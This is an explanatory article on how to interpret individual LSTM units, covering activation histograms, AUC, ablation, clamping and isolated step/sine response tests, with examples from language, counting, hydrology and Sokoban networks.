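# Explaining Individual LSTM Units by Their Activation Distributions and by Ablation

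## What an LSTM unit is and what explaining one would mean

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as the characters of a text or the hourly readings of a sensor, one element at a time. Each step passes a list of numbers to the next, and this list is the network's only record of what came earlier. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network in which every unit has a memory that holds a single number, with gates that control how the number changes and when other parts of the network receive it. One layer often has several hundred units, which many papers call cells or neurons. Researchers who want to explain a trained LSTM often begin with single units. They record the values a unit takes over many inputs or time steps (its activation distribution), or they disable the unit (ablation) and measure how the network's output changes.

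Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, proposed the design to solve a training problem. Training adjusts a recurrent network by sending an error signal backwards through the time steps. In earlier networks that signal shrank or grew exponentially with the number of steps, so they learned little about events far apart. An LSTM unit can carry the signal back without loss, and in the 1997 experiments LSTMs learned to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps. By the mid-2010s LSTMs were among the most common models for text and speech. Transformers have since replaced them in most language modelling, partly because transformers train more efficiently, according to *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation* (2026). Much of the research on single LSTM units therefore dates from 2015 to 2021. Work on LSTM units continues. *Time-Warping Recurrent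 Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) adapts LSTMs to predict the moisture of twigs and logs, and Kavuncu and Hafez (2026), in *LSTM-UT*, put an LSTM-style memory inside a transformer that applies the same block repeatedly.

### The update for one unit

At each time step *t*, a unit computes two numbers:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,z_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

The cell state $c_t$ is the number the unit stores, and $c_{t-1}$ is the number it stored one step earlier. The candidate $z_t$, which lies between −1 and 1, is a proposed addition to the cell state. Three gates, each between 0 and 1, control the unit. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate the unit adds. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old value it keeps, so a value near 1 means remembering, despite the gate's name. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much the unit passes to the rest of the network.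 The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, which, as *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) points out, gives the unit's output the same range as an ordinary recurrent unit's. This output, $h_t$, is called the hidden state, and it is the only value that other units receive.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used gates to resolve conflicting demands on the weights. Without gates, the same incoming weight would have to store some inputs and shut out others, and the same outgoing weight would have to retrieve the stored value at one moment and keep it from disturbing other units at the next. Their version had only input and output gates, and it always carried over the old value in full. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, describe the later addition of the forget gate, which allowed a network to reset its own memory.

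Starting from an empty memory and applying the first equation repeatedly gives

$$c_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t}\Big(\prod_{r=s+1}^{t} f_r\Big)\, i_s z_s$$

The stored number is a weighted sum of everything the unit has written, with each write weighted by the product of all the forget gates since. If the forget gate is 0.99 at every step, about 90% of a value remains after ten steps, compared with about 35% if the gate is 0.9.

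Nothing in the two update equations refers to another unit. The other units come in through the gates. In a layer of *N* units, the forget gate of unit *k* is

$$f_t^{(k)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{m} W^{f}_{km}\,x_t^{(m)} + \sum_{j=1}^{N} R^{f}_{kj}\,h_{t-1}^{(j)} + b^{f}_k\Big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step *t*, with components numbered by *m*. The weights $W^f$ connect the input to the gate, the weights $R^f$ connect the previous hidden states to it, and $b^f_k$ is a constant. The function σ(*a*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The input gate and the output gate have the same form with weights of their own, and so does the candidate, with tanh in place of σ. (In a variant with so-called peephole connections, a unit's gates also receive that unit's own cell state.)

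Each unit therefore has four recurrent weights from every unit in the layer, including itself. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) examines a language model with 650 units per layer, so each unit has 2,600 incoming recurrent weights, only 4 of which come from the unit itself. A unit's memory is separate from the others in the narrow sense that no other unit's cell state enters its update directly. But what the unit adds to its memory, keeps there and outputs can depend on the whole layer, and any explanation of a single unit has to account for that.

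### Cell state and hidden state in a four-step example

Suppose a unit stores a value at step 1, holds it for two steps with the output gate shut, and then opens the gate.

| Step | f | i | z | o | c | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: write | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2: hold | 1 | 0 | any | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3: hold | 1 | 0 | any | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4: show | 1 | 0 | any | 1 | 0.9 | tanh 0.9 ≈ 0.72 |

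(Real gates come close to 0 and 1 without reaching them, since σ never does.) The cell state is 0.9 at every step, while the hidden state is zero for the first three of the four steps. Suppose the unit writes 0.9 after a singular noun and −0.9 after a plural one. At every step, a histogram of the cell state over many sentences has two clean peaks, one for each kind of noun. A histogram of the hidden state over all four steps has a tall spike at zero and two small peaks at 0.72 and −0.72, which come entirely from step 4. Someone who recorded only the hidden states at steps 1 to 3 would conclude that the unit has nothing to do with nouns. If they recorded only cell states instead, they would see the noun's number from the start but could easily miss that no other unit receives it before step 4.

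The two values also differ in scale. A hidden state always lies between −1 and 1, while a cell state can grow by almost 1 at every step if the unit keeps adding to it without forgetting. Tanh flattens the differences between large cell states, so a cell state of 3 gives a hidden state of at most 0.995, and a cell state of 6 gives at most 0.99999. A unit that counts something may therefore have a cell state that climbs steadily and a hidden state that hardly changes after the first few counts.

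*A Way out of the Odyssey* (2016) calls the hidden state "fast" because the unit recomputes it entirely at each step, and the cell state "slow" because part of it carries over. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) found no unit in its models whose output gate was consistently open or consistently shut, so the gap between the cell state and the hidden state changed over time for every unit. The paper's pictures of text coloured by a unit's activity plot tanh(*c*), the stored value before the output gate acts on it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that the distinction matters much less in a gated recurrent network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where the cell state looked very similar to the hidden state. Replacing the cell state carried over from the previous step with its average had little effect on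 play, but replacing the hidden state with its average left the network unable to solve a single level. In this network, information from earlier steps reached later ones mostly through the hidden state.

### Three questions about a unit

"Explaining a unit" can mean finding out what its value correlates with, whether the network's output depends on it, or whether the unit alone can steer the output. Each of these questions needs different evidence, and a good explanation in one sense may be a poor one in another.

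Researchers answer the question about correlation by recording the unit's activations while the network runs on real sequences. They split the activations by some property of the input, such as whether the subject of the sentence is singular, and look at how far the two distributions overlap. The less they overlap, the more selective the unit is for that property, though there are several measures of selectivity. High selectivity shows that the information is present in the unit, but not that anything later in the network uses it. The unit may also be tracking a different property that is correlated with the one being tested. Lakretz and colleagues, for instance, were looking for units that track how deeply nested a sentence is at each word. Depth tends to rise with a word's position in the sentence, so a unit that tracked only position would have seemed to track syntax. They had to sample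 their sentences so that depth and position were no longer correlated.

Ablation tests whether the output depends on the unit. It replaces the unit's value with one that carries no information about the input, usually zero, and measures the change in output. The unit's hidden state affects the output directly through the readout weights, which connect it to the network's output layer. In a language model, the output layer gives every possible next word or character a score, and the unit's direct contribution to a score is its hidden state times the readout weight for that word or character. The hidden state also affects the output indirectly through the recurrent weights, because it enters the gates and candidates of all units at the next step. One can read the direct effect from the weights, but measuring both effects generally requires ablating the unit in the running network.

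Ablating a unit may change little if other units carry the same information, which is called redundancy. The unit in the example at step 4 has a hidden state of 0.72. Suppose its readout weight is +1 for the word "is" and −1 for "are". The scores are logarithms of unnormalised probabilities, so the unit adds about 1.43 to the log-odds of "is" over "are". If the rest of the network is neutral, the odds are about 4.2 to 1 in favour of "is", and setting the hidden state to zero makes them even. If a second unit has the same value and weights, the odds are about 18 to 1, and ablating one of the two units reduces them to 4.2 to 1. The network still prefers "is", so a researcher who counts only correct choices would record no effect, even though the ablated unit contributes to the output.

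An ablation can also mislead in the opposite direction. If a unit's hidden state is 0.7 on every input, it carries no information, but replacing it with zero may still damage the output badly because the later layers have adjusted to that constant. The unit's average value would be a better replacement. The choice of replacement is one of several choices that affect an ablation's result.

Steering calls for clamping, which means holding a unit at a chosen value to see whether the output moves in the expected direction. In the one-unit version of the example, clamping the hidden state to −0.72 turns odds of 4.2 to 1 for "is" into odds of 4.2 to 1 for "are", whereas ablation could only make them even. Clamping is the more demanding test in that it requires predicting which value produces which output. The result still depends on the other units. With the redundant second unit in place at +0.72,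 the same clamp only cancels that unit's effect, and the odds end up even. Kavuncu and Hafez ran a related experiment on a whole memory. They trained models to recall earlier rows of a simple cellular automaton, a grid of bits that changes by a fixed rule, and then swapped the entire cell state between two inputs. For some earlier rows, the model recalled the other input's row, which is good evidence that it read those rows from the cell. The swap moved all the units together, so it doesn't show what any single unit could do.

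In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) take a unit out of a trained network with its own weights and feed it artificial signals. This experiment describes how the unit responds when no other unit is connected to it, which does not by itself answer any of the questions above. Isolating a unit from a layer of 650 removes 2,596 of its 2,600 recurrent weights, so they used ablation to check separately whether the description holds inside the network.

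### Local, sparse and distributed codes

How much these experiments can reveal about one unit depends on how the network spreads information across its units. In a local code one unit carries a given piece of information, in a sparse code a few units do, and in a distributed code many units carry it together. Lakretz and colleagues reasoned that if the code is local or sparse, ablating a unit that carries the information should drastically reduce performance, so one can search for such a code by ablating each unit in turn.

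Psychologists and neuroscientists have argued about local codes for decades, often under the name "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to one thing, such as one's grandmother. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a definition by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, under which a local unit stands for a single familiar thing and plays no direct part in representing any other. This is stricter than requiring high selectivity for one property, because it also rules out any other role for the unit. *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* gives two conditions for a distributed code: a pattern over several neurons represents each concept, and each neuron helps represent more than one concept. Nobody can therefore interpret a unit in a distributed code without knowing the state of the others.

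A toy case with two units illustrates this. Let *A* and *B* be two unrelated properties of the input, each worth 0.4 when present and −0.4 when absent. Let one unit equal *A* + *B* and the other *A* − *B*. The first unit is 0.8 when both properties are present, −0.8 when both are absent, and 0 otherwise. Its correlation is 0.71 with *A* and 0.71 with *B*. On half of all inputs it is 0 and gives no information about *A*. A researcher who studied only the first unit might well call it a noisy detector of *A*, although half the sum of the two units equals *A* exactly on every input.

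Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the LSTM with distributed codes in mind. They let several memory cells share one pair of gates because, they argued, it is not easy to code a distributed input within a single cell. Whether a trained network uses local or distributed codes seems to depend partly on its task. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) describes recurrent networks that Bowers and colleagues trained as models of human short-term memory. Some units became perfectly selective for one letter or word when the networks had to recall a series of words, but no such units appeared when the networks learned letters or words one at a time. Bowers and colleagues argued that a network holding several words at once needs local codes, because overlapping distributed patterns would blend and become ambiguous. One network can also hold the same information in both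 forms. Lakretz and colleagues found the grammatical number of a sentence's subject in two specialised units and, in a less durable form, in the activity of many others.

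## What a unit's activation values show on real sequences

Recording a unit's activations on ordinary data does not change the network, so the values show how the unit behaves in normal operation, with all its recurrent inputs intact. Recording also takes little compute, since one pass through a corpus gives the values of every unit. Deciding how to arrange and interpret these values is the difficult part.

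### From a recording to a distribution

A researcher must choose whether to record the cell state, the hidden state or one of the gates, and which time steps to include. Pooling all the steps of all the sequences gives a large sample, but much of it may be repetitive. A unit that holds one value throughout a 200-character quotation contributes 200 nearly identical points, and a statistical test that treats them as independent will greatly overstate the significance of its results. Taking one position from each sequence avoids this. For example, a researcher looking for number units, which store whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, could record one value per sentence just before the verb. However, a unit that matters only at other positions will then appear inactive.

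Finally, the researcher splits the values by a label, such as whether a character is inside quotation marks, and compares the shapes of the resulting distributions. Two separate peaks suggest that the unit acts as a switch, as in the well-known unit with one peak for positive product reviews and another for negative ones. A long tail, with most values near zero and a few large ones, suggests the unit responds to something rare. The average of such a unit is close to zero under almost any label, so researchers have to look at the large values individually. If values cluster at the ends of the range (near 0 or 1 for a gate, near −1 or 1 for a hidden state), the unit is saturated, and moderate differences in its input hardly affect it.

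A histogram discards the order of the values, which can hide what a unit does. Suppose a unit's value falls evenly from +1 to −1 over each line of text and jumps back to +1 when the next line starts. If all lines have the same length, the histogram is flat, as it would be for uniformly random numbers, even though the value gives the exact position in the line. Plotting the value against the position makes this obvious.

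### Units in character-level language models

Karpathy and colleagues found a unit much like this one. They wanted to know whether ordinary training on real text can produce an LSTM unit that tracks whether the text is inside quotation marks. A person can set weights by hand that do this, but to their knowledge nobody had shown that training finds such weights.

Karpathy and colleagues trained networks to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. The novel has about 3.3 million characters of almost plain English. The kernel code has about 6.2 million characters, with far more brackets, indentation and other formal structure. The networks had one to three layers and between about 50,000 and 1.3 million parameters. The researchers then looked for interpretable units in the best LSTM for each text by colouring every character according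 to the unit's stored value.

One unit's activation was high at the start of each line and fell slowly with every character until the next line. Another unit switched on inside quotation marks. Others switched on inside comments or the parentheses of an "if" statement, and one unit's activation rose as the code became more deeply indented.

The quote unit stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters. This is surprising because training backpropagated errors through only 100 steps, so it did not directly train the network to track a quotation mark for longer than that. Karpathy and colleagues suggested that such units first develop on shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones. That seems plausible, because a unit that switches on at an opening mark, keeps its value and switches off at the closing mark follows a rule that doesn't depend on the quotation's length.

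The coloured text does not show how the unit keeps its value for so long. If the unit only stores the value, its forget gate must average about 0.997 to retain half of it after 230 steps. A unit with a lower forget gate could also keep the value by continually rewriting it, for example through the recurrent weight from its own hidden state. Recordings of the gates help distinguish these two mechanisms.

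### Gate saturation plots

Karpathy and colleagues called a gate left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9. They measured the fraction of time each gate spent in each state on test text, then plotted the gate using the two fractions as coordinates. A gate almost always above 0.9 appears in the bottom right corner, and one almost always below 0.1 appears in the top left. A gate that mostly takes intermediate values appears near the origin.

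Several forget gates were in the bottom right corner, so their units almost never discarded anything. Karpathy and colleagues described these units as nearly perfect integrators, which add up what they receive without losing it. No forget gate was in the top left corner, so no unit cleared its memory at every step and worked only from the current input. The output gates were in neither corner because none was consistently open or shut.

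Gates in the first layer rarely had activations near 0 or 1, whereas many gates in the higher layers were close to binary. Karpathy and colleagues found this pattern in all their models and wrote that they struggled to explain it.

The cut-off of 0.9 is rather coarse for forget gates. Gates that stay at 0.91 and 0.997 both count as right-saturated, but a unit loses half of its stored value in about 7 steps with the first and about 230 with the second. A plot of this half-life, which is ln 0.5 / ln *f* for a constant forget gate *f*, would show which units can carry information across a long quotation.

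Karpathy and colleagues also tested whether the network's predictions used distant text. They compared the LSTM with a model that predicts each character from the 20 before it. On *War and Peace*, the LSTM was much better at predicting the end of a line, which comes about every 70 characters. On the Linux code, it was only slightly better at predicting a closing brace when the opening brace was within 20 characters, but its advantage grew at distances up to about 60 characters and then slowly shrank. These results are good evidence that the network as a whole tracks line length and open braces. They are consistent with the line-length unit, but could also occur if the network got this information from other units.

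### Threshold accuracy and AUC

Text coloured by a unit's activation can convince a reader that the unit follows one property, but comparing hundreds of units requires a numerical score. The simplest is threshold accuracy. The researcher chooses a cut-off, assigns values above it to one class and values below it to the other, and calculates the fraction assigned correctly.

A second measure, AUC, does not require choosing a cut-off. It is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves from the top of the range to the bottom and both rates rise from 0 to 1. AUC equals the probability that a random value from the first class is higher than a random value from the second, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation. A value below 0.5 means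 the unit's activations tend to be higher for the second class.

If the values in each class follow a bell curve with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and if the two classes are equally common, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\Big(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{2\sigma}\Big), \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\Big(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\Big)$$

with the cut-off halfway between the means. Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*.

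If a unit has class means of +0.6 and −0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3, its two peaks hardly overlap, and a cut-off at zero classifies 97.7% of cases correctly. For a weak unit with means of +0.1 and −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the same cut-off is correct only 57.9% of the time, and the two histograms look almost identical. Averaging 100 such weak units with independent noise leaves the class means unchanged but reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √100 = 10.

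| | Class means | Standard deviation | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | ±0.6 | 0.3 | 97.7% | 0.998 |
| One weak unit | ±0.1 | 0.5 | 57.9% | 0.61 |
| Average of 100 weak units | ±0.1 | 0.05 | 97.7% | 0.998 |

The 100 weak units together are exactly as informative as unit A. A network could contain both, and the output layer could use either to recover the property. So even when one unit has a clean distribution, other units may carry the same information, and they may contribute to the output even if each one separates the property poorly on its own.

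This result depends heavily on the noise being independent between units. If the noise in each pair of weak units has a correlation of 0.1, the average of 100 units is right only 72.8% of the time, and adding more units of the same kind can never raise that above about 73.6%. Units in one layer share their inputs, so some correlation is likely. Measuring how much a real network could recover from its weak units requires recording many units together.

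If only 10% of characters are inside quotation marks, always guessing "outside" is right 90% of the time, so a unit with 90% accuracy may not distinguish inside from outside. AUC doesn't depend on how common the classes are. It depends only on the order of the values, so it is the same for a cell state *c* and for tanh(*c*). It can differ for the hidden state, which multiplies tanh(*c*) by an output gate that changes from step to step.

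AUC fails when a unit responds most strongly to the middle of a range. *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi, 2026) gives examples from a network that counts objects as a robot arm visits them one at a time. Units 364, 404 and 407 in the first layer were most active for the numbers 2, 5 and 8 respectively. A unit that peaks at 5 may have an AUC close to 0.5 for telling large numbers from small ones, even though it responds to number. Plotting the unit's mean activation for each number (its tuning curve) shows the peak.

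Computing AUC for several delays can also help. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* does this for the Sokoban-playing network, where each channel is one unit repeated at every square of the game board. Some channels predicted moves well up to about 10 steps ahead, while others predicted moves further away, until the end of the game. A third group had an AUC of nearly 1 for the next move but was not useful beyond it. Testing only the next move would have missed the channels that store long-term plans.

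### Counting units

Interpretation is easier when the task determines what a unit has to store. A standard example is the language *aⁿbⁿ*, whose strings have some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. A network that reads one letter at a time has to keep count to recognise these strings at any length.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, showed that one LSTM unit can do the counting. Set the forget gate and the input gate to 1, and the update becomes

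$$c_t = c_{t-1} + z_t$$

If the candidate $z_t$ is +1 for every *a* and −1 for every *b*, and the unit starts at zero, then after *p* letters *a* and *q* letters *b* the cell state is

$$c = p - q$$

For the string *aaabbb*, the cell state takes the values 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. It ends at zero for a correct string and below zero for a string with too many *b*s. The unit can also hold its count (input gate 0, forget gate 1) or reset it (both gates 0).

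All these settings are at the ends of the ranges of the gates and the candidate. Weiss and colleagues argued that training can reach and keep them fairly easily, because large weights push the values to those ends. They contrasted the LSTM with a simpler relative, the gated recurrent unit, or GRU. A GRU unit's new value is a weighted average of its old value and a candidate between −1 and 1, so it can never exceed 1. To count, it would have to take small, very precise steps inside that range.

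They then trained LSTMs and GRUs with 10 units on *aⁿbⁿ* strings with *n* up to 100. The LSTM recognised the language correctly up to *n* = 256. The GRU made mistakes even within the training range, accepting strings with one *b* too many once *n* was above 38. On a test set of 1,000 strings, the LSTM was right every time and the GRU 87.0% of the time. A plot of the LSTM's cell states for 1,000 *a*s followed by 1,000 *b*s clearly shows the counting, with values climbing and then descending. On a harder language, *aⁿbⁿcⁿ*, two LSTM units did the counting. The GRU's recorded activations showed no clear counting units.

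The recorded values suggest that the LSTM misclassified the long string in that plot because its gates come close to 1 without reaching it, which makes the steps up and down differ slightly. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a unit that adds 0.99 for each *a* and subtracts 0.98 for each *b*. After *n* of each, 0.01*n* is left over. This reaches 1 when *n* = 100, and it then takes one more *b* to bring the count back to about zero. The real network did not fail until *n* was above 256, so its steps must have matched better than this, or its output layer must have tolerated some error. When the LSTM began to fail, it rejected *aⁿbⁿ* and accepted strings with one extra *b*, as a drifting counter would.

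The case for the counting unit is stronger than for most units found by inspection, because the equations predict the whole course of the cell state and an imperfection in the counter predicts the network's particular mistake. Felix Gers and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained LSTMs on similar languages in 2001. *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018) reports that Gers and Schmidhuber's recordings of cell states and gates showed the networks counting up and down at the appropriate places.

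The choice between *c* and *h* is especially important here, because tanh flattens the differences between large counts. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) found in experiments that the hidden state saturated faster than the count required. According to the paper, a saturated hidden state keeps the gates steady, which makes the counting consistent, but it gives the final classifier little information. A researcher who recorded only hidden states would see a unit that switches on and stays on for most of the string, and might call it a detector of long strings.

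The result also depends on the label. Suppose we test whether a perfect counter's cell state separates the two letters in a string of 100 *a*s followed by 100 *b*s. The cell state rises from 1 to 100 during the *a*s and falls from 99 to 0 during the *b*s, so the two distributions are almost the same and the AUC is about 0.51. By this measure, the unit seems unrelated to the letters, although every change in its value depends on which letter the network has just read.

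### A unit that follows snow

When an LSTM models a physical system, the task often suggests what its units might store, but we can't be sure that they do. In *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) studied LSTMs that predict how much water flows out of a river basin. Snow that falls in December may not reach the river until May, so a good prediction requires some record of the winter. Hydrologists' own models contain explicit stores for snow, soil moisture and groundwater, and Kratzert and colleagues investigated whether any LSTM unit had learned to behave like one of these stores.

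They trained a separate network with 10 units for each of two basins. Snow makes up 56% of the precipitation in basin A and none in basin B. Each network predicted the river's discharge for each day from the previous 365 days of precipitation, solar radiation, minimum and maximum temperature, and vapour pressure. The test scores were 0.76 for basin A and 0.72 for basin B, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average discharge.

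Kratzert and colleagues then correlated each cell state with the water stored as snow, in the upper soil and in the lower soil. The data contained no measurements of these stores, so they used values from an established hydrological model. They acknowledged that this was far from ideal, but trusted its trends. Cell 4 of the basin A network had the highest correlation with snow.

To find out what drove this cell, they used integrated gradients, which moves the input in small steps from a baseline to the real weather and adds up how much each input variable changes the cell along the way. They had standardised the inputs, so their baseline of zeros represents average weather every day. In the year they examined, precipitation had the largest positive influence on the cell and solar radiation had a negative one, and these influences appeared only when the temperature was around or below freezing.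 The cell's value began to build up in October as temperatures dropped and fell when the weather warmed.

The second analysis adds a lot, because the correlation alone is weak evidence. Snow rises and falls once a year, but so do temperature and sunshine, among other things. Two sine waves with a period of one year have a correlation of 0.87 if one lags the other by 30 days, and 0.51 if it lags by 60 days. Kratzert and colleagues displayed correlations above 0.5, so a cell that tracked only the season could easily have been included. However, such a cell would not be expected to respond to precipitation in freezing weather. A further check would be to compare the same date in snowy and dry winters, which removes the effect of the season. The gradient analysis covers only one cell in one example year.

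The other correlations were less clear. In both basins, several cells correlated with both the upper and the lower soil store. Correlations with the lower store, which feeds the river in dry periods, were much higher in basin B, even though the slow flow from this store makes up only about 44% of the discharge there, compared with 66% in basin A. Kratzert and colleagues could not explain this and called the correlation analysis "difficult to interpret in detail".

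*Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology* (2020) made a similar comparison against a more reliable reference. Its LSTM learned to reproduce river flow from a computer simulation, so the simulated snowpack and soil water were the true states behind the training data. The network never received either quantity, but some of its hidden features followed them over time. The paper still suggests that capturing such states effectively might require new variants of the LSTM.

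A cell state that correlates strongly with a physical quantity over time may not match it across locations. *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026) examines a network whose cell states must conserve water, which gives them a much clearer physical meaning than ordinary cell states have. These cell states followed satellite-based estimates of soil moisture closely from day to day and month to month. But the network stored the most water in substantially different places from those where the estimates showed the most moisture. Errors in the estimates may partly explain this mismatch, since they are less reliable under snow and a separate hydrological simulation also gave some reason to doubt their spatial pattern. Without a reliable reference, we can't tell from the mismatch whether the interpretation of the cell states is wrong.

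### Selected examples and whole layers

Published examples of interpretable units are usually the best ones found. The quote unit's behavior is very unlikely to be a coincidence, since it has the right value for hundreds of characters in a row. But a network with 1.3 million parameters has several hundred units, and a few striking examples don't show how common such units are.

When effects are weaker, selecting the most extreme unit from many can make an uninformative unit look informative. Suppose that none of the 650 units in a layer carries any information about a label, and a researcher computes each unit's AUC on 50 sentences from each class. A single AUC will typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.06 through chance. If the units vary independently, the most extreme of the 650 will differ by about 0.19, for an AUC of 0.69 or 0.31. That looks better than the weak unit in the earlier example,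 which carried real information and had an AUC of 0.61. Choosing the unit on one set of sentences and measuring it on another avoids this problem.

Some recent studies report on every unit. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* inspected all 96 channels of the Sokoban network by hand and could not interpret 21 of them. The paper then used AUC to label channels automatically in four other networks, trained from different random starting points, and found the same kinds of channel. Repeating the analysis guards against generalizing from a pattern that happens to appear in only one network.

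Shangguan and colleagues classified all 512 units they recorded in the counting network. Activity rose with the number of objects in 144 units (28%), fell in 140 (27%), and showed no significant selectivity in the remaining 228. More than half of the units therefore carried some information about number, and the units that peak at 2, 5 and 8 are examples of a code shared by many units. The average activity of both selective groups changed roughly with the logarithm of the number, which resembles recordings from animal brains. A simpler explanation for the individual units could be that their values drift with elapsed time, since the robot visits one object at a time and takes more steps to count to eight than to two. Varying the pauses between objects would help to distinguish the effect of number from that of elapsed time.

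Averaging across sequences can also hide how a unit behaves on individual sequences. *Non-linear mechanical field reconstruction* (2026) uses an LSTM to predict the stress in a metal plate as forces deform it in one direction and then another. The paper shows the hidden state of each of 64 units at each time step, averaged over all test sequences. Some units' averages stayed steady throughout, and the paper links these "memory" units to the metal's accumulated deformation. Others responded briefly at steps 25, 50 and 75, when the direction of loading changed, and the paper calls these "event" units.

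The direction of loading was random, so a unit that went up when the plate stretched and down when it was compressed would average out to about zero. A unit with the same value on every input would look like a memory unit, although it would store nothing about the input. The spread of values at each step, split by the direction of loading, would distinguish these cases. *Non-linear mechanical field reconstruction* found that two combinations of the 64 units accounted for about 88% of the variance in the hidden states, and four for more than 95%. Most of the units must therefore be mixtures of the same few signals, so naming them separately is less informative. The paper leaves the physical meaning of the hidden state as an open question.

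### Whether the network uses what a unit stores

Kratzert and colleagues traced how the weather influenced the snow cell, but not how the cell influenced the predicted discharge. The prediction depends directly only on the last day's hidden states, so the cell could track the snow all winter and still contribute nothing directly if its output gate were closed on that day. None of their experiments removed the cell or changed its value, so they don't rule out that the network got most of its information about snow from other cells.

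Earlier researchers had trained probes on the Sokoban network, simple classifiers that predict future moves from a weighted combination of all the channels. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, these probes gave weight both to channels that represent the plan and to channels that only correlate with it. Recordings alone could not have told the two kinds apart, because both predict the moves. The paper therefore altered the network's activations to make the agent take a different move, either by changing the plan channels directly or by following the probe. For channels that represent the agent's own path, direct changes succeeded in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for changes that followed the probe. For channels that represent the paths of boxes, the figures were much closer, at 86.3% and 82.5%.

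## Testing isolated units with steps and sine waves

A recording on real data shows how a unit responds to the combined influence of the input, its own memory and the hidden states of every other unit in the layer. Electrical engineers often study an unfamiliar circuit by disconnecting it, feeding it a simple signal and measuring the output. A step, which jumps from one level to another and stays there, shows how quickly the circuit reacts. A sine wave shows how strongly it follows a regular oscillation.

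Hasani and colleagues applied this procedure to single LSTM units. Most earlier work on interpreting units dealt with text and required detailed knowledge of the data, whereas steps and sine waves can also be used to test units trained on prices, images or proteins. The test scores each unit on properties such as speed and strength but does not assign it a meaning such as "inside quotation marks".

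### Five scores for each unit

The procedure takes one unit at a time out of a trained network, together with its input weights and the recurrent weights from its own hidden state. With one input channel, the forget gate of the isolated unit is

$$f_t = \sigma\big(w^f x_t + r^f h_{t-1} + b^f\big)$$

where the weights $w^f$ and $r^f$ keep their trained values. The other two gates and the candidate have the same form. (The equations in the paper leave out the constant $b^f$.)

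The step signal is 0 for the first half of the test and 1 for the second half. The sine wave is $\sin(2\pi\nu t)$ with frequency ν. Hasani and colleagues adapted both signals to the range and main frequencies of the training data, then computed five metrics from the unit's hidden state.

| Metric | Signal | Definition | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output change | Step | Final steady output minus the output before the jump | Strength of the unit, and whether it goes up or down |
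| Settling time | Step | Steps from the jump until the output is within a 90% window of its final value | Separating fast units from slow ones |
| Amplitude | Sine | Difference between the highest and lowest output in a cycle | Ranking units by their contribution |
| Frequency | Sine | The frequency with the most energy in the output | Finding units that change the rhythm of the input |
| Correlation | Sine | $\sum_t (x_t-\bar{x})(h_t-\bar{h})$ | Whether input and output rise and fall together |

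The last metric does not divide the sum by the size of the two signals, so it is not a correlation in the usual sense. It grows with the length of the test and the amplitude of the response, and it can exceed 1. It also depends on timing, so a response that lags the sine wave by a quarter of a cycle scores zero, however large it is.

The frequency metric can detect some nonlinear behaviour. An LSTM unit multiplies its candidate by a gate, and if both follow the input, the product contains a sin² term, which oscillates twice as fast as the input. But a unit that flattens the sine wave into an almost square wave is far from linear, and its strongest frequency is still that of the input, because the next strongest component of a square wave has only a ninth as much energy. An unchanged frequency is therefore weak evidence that a unit responds linearly.

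### Settling time for fixed gates

If the gates and the candidate are constant after the jump, we can calculate how fast the cell state settles. Its update is

$$c_t = f\,c_{t-1} + i\,z$$

The cell state stops changing when it reaches a value $c^*$ that satisfies $c^* = f c^* + i z$, so

$$c^* = \frac{i z}{1-f}$$

Subtracting $c^*$ from both sides of the update gives $c_t - c^* = f\,(c_{t-1} - c^*)$. Each step multiplies the remaining distance by *f*, so if the cell state is $c_0$ at the moment of the jump, then

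$$c_t - c^* = f^{\,t}\,(c_0 - c^*)$$

The cell state has covered 90% of its change when $f^t = 0.1$, which means

$$t = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln f}$$

This is 4 steps for a forget gate of 0.5, 22 for 0.9 and 230 for 0.99, rounded up to whole steps. The forget gate alone determines how quickly the cell state moves, so the input gate and the candidate, which determine how far it moves, don't appear in the formula.

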